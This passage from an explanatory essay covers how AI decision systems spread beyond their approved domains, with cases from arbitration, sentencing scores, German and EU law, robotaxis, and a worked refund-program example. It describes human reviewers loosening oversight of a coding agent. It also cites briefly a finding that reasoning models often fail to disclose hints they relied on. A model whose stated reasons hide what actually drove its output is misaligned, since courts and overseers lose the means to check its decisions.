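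The jump in alerts was a useful warning for the hospitals. A retailer could likewise watch for changes in the share of claims that its program pays or escalates. But if locker claims replaced other lost-parcel claims one for one, that share would barely move, so the retailer also has to count the claims of each type.

Since July 2026, the American Arbitration Association has asked on its platform, where relevant, for information about homeowners on either side of a case. A dispute between a contractor and a homeowner counts as a construction case, just as one between two building firms does, but the homeowner may never have read a building contract before. If the share of homeowners rose sharply, the association would be running a consumer service while still labeling the cases "construction."

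### Human review that loosens with familiarity

An AI system that is only allowed to draft decisions can end up making them, without anyone choosing to allow it, if the people reviewing its drafts stop reading carefully.

Anthropic (2026) measured part of this habit in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, using records from Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

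Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be better oversight, since a developer who knows where the agent tends to fail can concentrate on those places. But interrupting works only if somebody is watching, and neither figure includes mistakes that nobody noticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning, which would explain part of the rise.

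A company might have justified using the agent because a developer approved each command. If its developers behaved like Anthropic's users, that reason would no longer hold in two out of five sessions among its most experienced staff, even though the company had never changed its policy.

Arbitrators could develop similar habits. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show that use creates trust. The association also has a product to sell. Growing trust would be welcome only if the drafts were good enough to justify it, which a survey of users can't establish.

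Software can make careless review easier. The association's July release notes list a fix for a fault that had let arbitrators move on to award amounts before completing their required feedback on the key issues. Nothing in the notes suggests that any arbitrator did this, but until the fix, the required review depended on the arbitrator's own diligence.

If reviewers spend less time on each case while the cases stay equally difficult, that is probably the best sign that review is loosening.

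### Scores and rulings that others reuse

Once a score exists, using it for another purpose takes almost no effort. The new users may not know what the score measures or how its designers tested it, and the designers may be unaware of the new use.

*Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), describes the sentencing of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. His lawyer and the prosecutor agreed on a year in county jail, followed by supervision. The judge then saw Zilly's high scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and sentenced him to two years in state prison instead. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had created the program, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have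 given that term if he had never seen the scores.

The program was meant largely to help officials decide what treatment and supervision an offender needed. The stakes there were fairly limited, since a mistake might put someone in a course they didn't need. But judges also came to use its scores in sentencing, where a mistake can mean extra months in prison. In *State v Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges go on considering the scores, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let a score determine the sentence.

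The American Arbitration Association's rules address this kind of reuse. If the parties agree at the start that their award will be only advisory, the rules forbid anyone to introduce it as evidence in another case. But they can't stop a bank from reading the award when a builder applies for a loan.

The American Arbitration Association has reused the system behind its AI Arbitrator. In March, the association (2026) described its Resolution Simulator as a tool for construction disputes that uses the same reasoning. By April, according to the law firm Dechert, the association planned to extend the simulator to commercial disputes from June, before the AI Arbitrator took them.

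Trying out commercial cases in simulation first was a reasonable way to limit the stakes, since a simulated decision binds nobody. But a simulated decision can still affect how a real dispute ends. Suppose the plasterer from the earlier dispute enters his side and gets a simulated award of $15,000. If he then settles for that amount, the simulator has in effect decided his claim without the builder's account. The settlement would also leave no actual award to check the prediction against.

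An operator can detect some reuse by checking who is requesting its scores and why. A request from a new department is a warning sign, as is a score that turns up in a letter or court file unrelated to the score's original purpose. Once someone copies a score into another record, the operator can't track what happens to it through its own logs.

### A domain reshaped to suit the machine

People can change cases to fit a system instead of moving the system to new cases. They may replace a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", with a rule, such as "drive below 50 km/h". Or they may replace a fact that isn't recorded with one that is. Robodebt, for example, used yearly pay in place of what people earned each fortnight.

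Governments were doing this long before modern AI. American disability benefits depend partly on whether a person can do any work that exists in the national economy. Officials used to rely on vocational experts to answer that question case by case. In 1978 the government introduced tables that gave an answer for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience. Human judges applied the tables, and the Supreme Court upheld them in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983).

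The tables made decisions faster and more consistent, which matters when two people with the same bad back would otherwise get different answers. They also made decisions easier to check, because an auditor could look up the right result. But the auditor could only check whether the judge had used the table correctly, not whether a particular 54-year-old could find and keep a job. The government recognised this limit and left some conditions, such as mental illness, largely outside the tables.

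In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) contrast standardised "codified justice" with "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretion in individual cases. They expect AI to make codified justice cheaper and make it look more impartial, so people may come to value consistency more and discretion less. The public could then judge human decision-makers by standards that suit machines. They also worry about "datafication", in which the legal system gives more weight to what it can record and measure.

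*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a related danger. Courts often develop the law by departing from earlier decisions when circumstances or values change. A system trained on past decisions will tend to repeat them, and judges who defer to its suggestions will depart from precedent less often. Their decisions then resemble the old ones and may become training data for the next system.

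Both arguments are predictions, and neither establishes how large the effect would be. Quinn Emanuel describes the AI Arbitrator as applying "historical decision-making and a standardized rulebook", and regards predictability as one of its advantages. Most parties to a routine building dispute would probably agree. Lock-in is also less worrying in arbitration than in court because an award doesn't bind later parties. The danger grows if later versions are trained on awards that began as AI drafts, because the system would then learn partly from its own output.

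The platform's restriction to claims for money has a smaller effect of the same kind. A homeowner who wants a builder to come back and repair a roof can only ask for the cost of the repair. This makes the case easier to decide, but she may have to find another builder.

Error rates are a poor warning of this problem because they usually fall when an operator simplifies the question. Comparing the question on the current form with the one in the original law or contract works better.

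### Why operators let use spread

Most of the cost of an AI system comes before it makes its first decision. The American Arbitration Association hired QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, to help build its platform, and lawyers and arbitrators spent time testing it. Each new type of case costs comparatively little to add and brings in $2,500 per claim. Even as a nonprofit, the association has reason to add case types, because doing so spreads its costs and serves more people.

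A narrow domain can also fail for lack of customers. When a system has issued no awards after several months, its managers can either wait for evidence or offer the system to more people. The second option is easier to defend to a board that has paid for the platform.

The benefits of expansion are easier to see than the harms. An operator knows within weeks how many cases it has added and how much time it has saved. Wrong decisions take longer to discover, and people outside the organisation often bear the loss. On a smaller scale, a developer who turns on automatic approval saves time in every session, while a serious mistake may never happen.

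Reuse is also attractive because somebody else has already paid. The Wisconsin judge didn't have to commission a study of Zilly's chance of reoffending, because the number was in the file. Nobody had any reason to ask what producing a score suitable for sentencing would have cost.

The manager, the developer and the judge can each make an honest choice that seems reasonable in their position, and the system can still end up deciding cases that nobody would have approved at the start.

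### The case for expanding in stages

Supporters of expansion can reply that people should build trust in any new system this way. A junior doctor starts with simple cases and takes harder ones as supervisors gain confidence, and people don't consider that function creep. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* imagines businesses with many similar disputes running pilots and recording how long cases take, what they cost, how good the awards are and how often parties challenge them. Good results would make similar tools more likely to spread to other sectors.

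Supporters of expansion can also argue that refusing to expand harms people. Akin Gump notes that a cheaper process may help people who would otherwise drop a claim or accept a bad settlement because they can't afford to continue. A builder with an unpaid $30,000 invoice might spend most of that amount on an ordinary case. If the builder gives up, the outcome is as bad as a wrong decision, but no error rate will include it. A fair test of the AI Arbitrator would count those abandoned claims and allow for the mistakes that human arbitrators make.

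This strong argument defeats any proposal to freeze every system in its first domain. Its weakness is that a narrow start can produce only a little evidence. Suppose the association had audited 30 construction awards and found no serious mistakes. By the earlier formula, even a perfect checker could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require 300 awards without a serious mistake, which would take five years at five awards a month. Few organisations would wait that long, and meanwhile other people would go without a remedy.

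The association could learn faster by running the system on commercial disputes that human arbitrators have already decided, or by having it issue advisory awards, which the association's rules allow. Neither would fully replace real cases, because the old decisions may be wrong and parties may prepare less carefully when an award isn't binding. But unlike a clean record in construction, both would give evidence of how the system handles commercial disputes before anyone's money depended on it.

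The comparison with the junior doctor is also only partly right. The supervisor sees the doctor's work on harder cases and can withdraw permission for one type of case while the doctor continues with the others. Expanding the AI's use justifies trust in the same way only if someone checks the new cases separately and the operator is willing to stop taking them. Otherwise, each expansion makes the next one seem normal without showing that the AI handles the new cases well.

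The argument that AI improves access is strongest where people would otherwise get nothing and can decline the automated decision. A builder who chooses the AI Arbitrator because court is too expensive gains an option. When an insurer extends a prediction tool from rehabilitation stays to surgery, the patient gets no new remedy and can't opt out.

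## Rules that hold a system inside its domain

A rule that keeps an AI system inside its domain has to specify what it permits. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that permission should be given for one use, with a named organisation responsible for it, and never for a model in general.

Their reason is that a model's ability can change sharply between tasks that look alike. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' productivity and the quality of their work on many tasks, but consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. The experiment dates from 2023, and current models might well solve that problem. Even so, the retailer couldn't infer from a model's good record on parcels how it would do on coats that smell of smoke.

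### Six components and a minimum

Konrad and colleagues propose a report for every deployment, called Verification Coverage. Each of its six components scores 1 if the operator has it and has documented it well enough, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | What the operator of the parcel program would have to show |
|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the program's real use falls inside its declared scope |
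| Verifier Strength | That someone can check each refund, here against the carrier's scans |
| Monitoring Maturity | A sound plan for detecting errors and changes after launch |
| Accountability Clarity | Who answers for the refunds |
| Contestability | A way to appeal, with response times and results |
| Revocation Readiness | Thresholds for stopping, and a named person who can stop the program |

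The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, … v₆)

A program's score is the minimum of its scores on each requirement, so a program that has everything except a way to switch it off scores 0, whereas an average would give it 83%. The operator may not use the program until someone adds one. A score of 1 only makes a program eligible for approval.

The minimum rule is strict, because a device without a monitoring plan would fail however good its other evidence was. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices that the US regulator had approved, in which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for monitoring after release. Some of the devices that would fail surely help patients. For refunds the strictness does less harm, because a clerk can decide the claim instead.

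The yes-or-no scores are too crude for the rule, since an appeal that takes a year could score the same 1 as one that takes a week. More importantly here, none of the six components limits losses, so even an operator that scores 1 on all of them has to set a separate cap on the loss from any one fault.

### Domain Coverage in a small log

Domain Coverage is the share of logged requests that fall inside the declared scope. Suppose the parcel program may refund up to £50 on domestic orders that the carrier marks as lost, and it logs 10,000 decisions in a week.

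| Claim | Decisions | Inside the scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, up to £50, marked lost | 9,200 | Yes |
| Domestic, up to £50, marked delivered | 450 | No |
| International, up to £50, marked lost | 250 | No |
| Domestic, over £50, marked lost | 60 | No |
| Goods damaged on arrival | 40 | No |

Domain Coverage is 9,200 / 10,000, or 92%. Konrad and colleagues don't specify what share should earn this component a score of 1, and 92% could be much worse than it sounds. If the program gets 0.1% of decisions wrong inside its scope and 20% wrong outside it, it makes about 9 mistakes inside and 160 outside, so the 8% of decisions it should never have made produce about 95% of its mistakes.

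The figure also depends on what the operator counts. Customers will always send in some claims that don't fit, and a program that passes all 800 of them to a clerk is working properly, but counting requests would still give 92%. The operator should therefore count only the decisions the program made itself, with a target of 100%.

A manager can also reach 100% by rewriting the scope to include international orders. The log would then look perfect, so the operator should date each version of the scope and calculate the share against the version that was supported by evidence.

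### A smaller unit than the domain

Even a well-described domain may be too broad to permit as a whole. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that risk may vary more within a domain, such as decisions on government benefits, than between domains. In American unemployment insurance, their example, an agency might use AI to turn scanned forms into text, summarise documents, check draft decisions for errors, propose a decision or decide the whole claim. A misread form may take up a few minutes of a clerk's time, but an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of claimants of fraud, and some reported fines of up to $100,000.

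Martin and colleagues criticised a 2023 draft policy that would have applied the same safeguards to any federal AI system with a meaningful influence on benefits. They point out that if claimants could opt out of software that checks forms for blank entries, the agency would have to run two processes and everyone might wait longer. Delays were already a problem, with the share of unemployment claims that states paid on time falling from 97% before the pandemic to below 60% when applications surged.

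The argument is based on examples rather than measurements of risk in several domains, but the examples are convincing. They suggest that each permission should specify a type of case, an action and a degree of independence. The parcel program might have permission to pay refunds on lost parcels without review, and separate permission to draft refusals for a clerk to approve or reject. It would not be allowed to flag customers as dishonest.

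A system's degree of independence is the hardest thing to hold constant, because a clerk who approves every draft has in effect handed the decision to the system. Martin and colleagues recommend auditing samples regularly, with more scrutiny for more independent systems.

### Germany's test and Bavaria's exception

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed public authorities to issue decisions entirely by machine on two conditions. According to Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether or not to order the demolition of an illegal shed. A margin of judgment lets it make the final decision on whether a vague standard applies, as when it grades an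 exam answer.

Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, but only where they have no discretion or margin of judgment.

The German test excludes many cases in which nobody could say what the right answer was. But it concerns only the law, so a decision can pass the test and still rest on wrong facts. For example, the rules on the broadcasting fee may leave no choice about who owes it, while the broadcaster's records list the wrong person at the address. Section 35a also doesn't limit the sum at stake.

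Bavaria has now dropped both conditions for procedures under its own administrative law. The governing parties passed the law on 2 December 2026, according to the newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung, and Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* covered the parliamentary dispute that day. The bill, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), allows fully automated decisions and the use of AI unless other rules forbid them. Authorities must still review their automated systems regularly, and they may enforce an automated decision immediately only if a statute permits it.

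Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, named subsidies, public procurement, market licensing and simple building permits as sensible first uses. He argued that people make mistakes too, and that courts overturn some of their decisions. That is a fair point, but the bill's reasons for the two clauses on automation include no error rates for people or machines.

The most serious objection came from the state's administrative judges, whose association, Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), doubted that AI could properly weigh an individual case. It also asked what a court should review if nobody knows how the AI reached its result, since courts check discretionary decisions by examining the considerations behind them. An AI system can easily write out reasons, but Konrad and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning models often fail to disclose hints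 they used. Officials may also write reasons that aren't their real ones, but a court can at least question them.

Bavarians can still challenge these decisions in court. An opposition member, Horst Arnold, predicted a flood of lawsuits, which would shift the checking from the authorities to judges. If few people sue, most mistakes may go unchecked.

Austria has also widened the scope for automation. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house voted in September for a general legal basis for fully automated decisions. The law also covers benefits that people receive without applying, following the example of Austria's family allowance. These payments are a better place to start than building permits because a wrong payment mostly costs the state money. However, someone the system overlooks may never know.

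### What European Union law tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a limit on stakes. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Bavaria's government relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

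A refused £40 refund would often be too minor for Article 22, but a refused loan would usually fall under it. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an operator can add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to sign a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to a company that supplies scores even when someone else makes the final decision.

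The EU's AI Act regulates a system mainly according to its intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping judges interpret facts and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. An AI arbitrator that drafts awards in the EU would very probably be covered, even for a small claim. A marketplace's informal complaints process might not be, because the act's preamble refers to dispute resolution whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

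The act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as spotting duplicate documents. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The exemption fits the argument for smaller units, since software that sorts exhibits and software that drafts awards can be treated differently within the same arbitration.

General-purpose AI is harder to classify because a provider can describe its purpose in many ways. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

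If a customer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. In that case the customer has the legal duties but not the provider's knowledge of how the system fails. This may discourage careful companies from making such changes more than it discourages careless ones.

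Most of these duties don't apply yet, because amendments to the act delayed the high-risk rules. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for dispute resolution. Gardhouse and colleagues give 2 August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems. Companies that expand an AI system's use in Europe during the next year will mostly do so before the rules on changed purposes have practical force.

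### Driving conditions and planned changes

Engineers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system should work, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. The vehicle has to detect when it is leaving these conditions and respond in a planned way. Some systems alert a driver to take over, while a vehicle without a driver has to stop safely by itself.

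The parcel program could similarly check the country, the price and the carrier's scan before each refund, and pass the claim to a clerk if any value was missing or out of range. This would have stopped all 800 unauthorised decisions in the log. It would not detect a locker whose scanner had gone offline, because the false "lost" scan looks the same as a true one.

California let the robotaxi company Cruise expand in stages. In June 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, from 10 pm to 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 it allowed paid rides throughout the city at all hours. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state's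 Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The stages and the power to suspend were useful, but the vehicle made the injuries worse during a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. Konrad and colleagues rate American oversight of automated vehicles highly for monitoring, partly because companies must report certain crashes. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about this crash, so a rule for withdrawal needs evidence that doesn't come only from the operator.

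The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will test and introduce them, and their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

Such a plan might let a company retrain a program that detects lung nodules so that it works with a new scanner. It would not let the company extend the program to diagnosing heart disease, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The approach also suits refunds well, since a retailer could agree in advance how to add a second carrier with equivalent scans and reserve the full procedure for new kinds of dispute.

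### A gate for expansion

These rules can be combined into a gate that a new use has to pass. For the retailer, it could have five parts.

1. **Evidence.** The operator describes the type of case, the action and the degree of independence, and names the record that settles the question. It then runs the program on 300 past claims of the new type without affecting any customer. Two checkers decide the same claims without seeing the program's answers or each other's.
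2. **Decision.** A named person whose budget and targets don't depend on the expansion approves or rejects it in writing.
3. **Loss limit.** The new use gets its own daily budget, so that a fault in it can't draw on money meant for lost parcels.
4. **Fresh audit.** After launch, the operator draws a separate random sample of the new decisions. A clean record on lost parcels doesn't count towards it.
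5. **Withdrawal.** The operator sets a trigger before launch, keeps enough clerks to take the claims back, and can stop the new use without stopping the old one.

Suppose the trigger for stopping a program is three or more mistakes found in the first 300 sampled decisions. A program that is wrong 0.2% of the time has only about a 2% chance of being stopped. One that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 94% chance of being stopped if the checker catches every mistake, but a 58% chance if the checker catches only half. The operator should therefore measure the detection rate with planted mistakes before relying on the trigger.

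### From lost parcels to "item not as described"

Suppose the retailer now wants the program to handle claims that an item did not match its description. A customer bought a £30 jumper listed as wool and says it is acrylic. The retailer has the listing, the payment, the delivery scan and the customer's photo, all in digital form.

The claim fails the condition that the record must contain the disputed fact. The scan shows that a parcel arrived, and the listing shows what the retailer promised, but neither shows what the jumper is made of. The photo comes from the person who wants the refund. The retailer could still limit its losses with the same £50 limit and a separate budget, and could define the new claims clearly, but neither step would establish what the jumper is made of.

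The test on past claims would reveal the problem before launch. Suppose the two checkers agree on 298 of 300 lost parcels but on only 210 of 300 claims about descriptions. If each claim has a right answer, one checker must be wrong in each of the 90 disagreements, so on average the checkers are wrong at least 15% of the time. They couldn't reliably tell a program with a 1% error rate from one with a 10% error rate. A laboratory could test the wool, but that would be too expensive for a claim about a £30 jumper.

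The person deciding should reject the extension as a whole but could let the program refund customers when the warehouse's own scan shows that staff packed the wrong product. That record existed before the dispute and goes against the retailer's interest.

The retailer could also change its policy and refund anyone who sends an item back, whatever the reason. A return scan would then settle most claims, although it can't confirm that the jumper is in the parcel. This might be good business, but the program would no longer be deciding whether the description was accurate, so the retailer shouldn't present its refunds as evidence on that question.

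### What these rules can't prevent

A gate works only on changes people submit to it. If a member of the credit team copies refund histories into a spreadsheet and uses them to rank customers, the refund program's scope and log don't change. Access controls make this copying harder but can't undo it once it has happened.

A rule also cannot make a reviewer think. The retailer can require the auditor to spend ten minutes on each sampled case and can measure the time, but the auditor can let the ten minutes pass without examining the case.

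The people who set a limit can also remove it. Bavaria's parliament did so openly, after a debate and over the objections of the state's administrative judges' association. A retailer's board could do it in an afternoon. A written rule requiring evidence before any new use would at least force the board to record that it had approved the use without that evidence.
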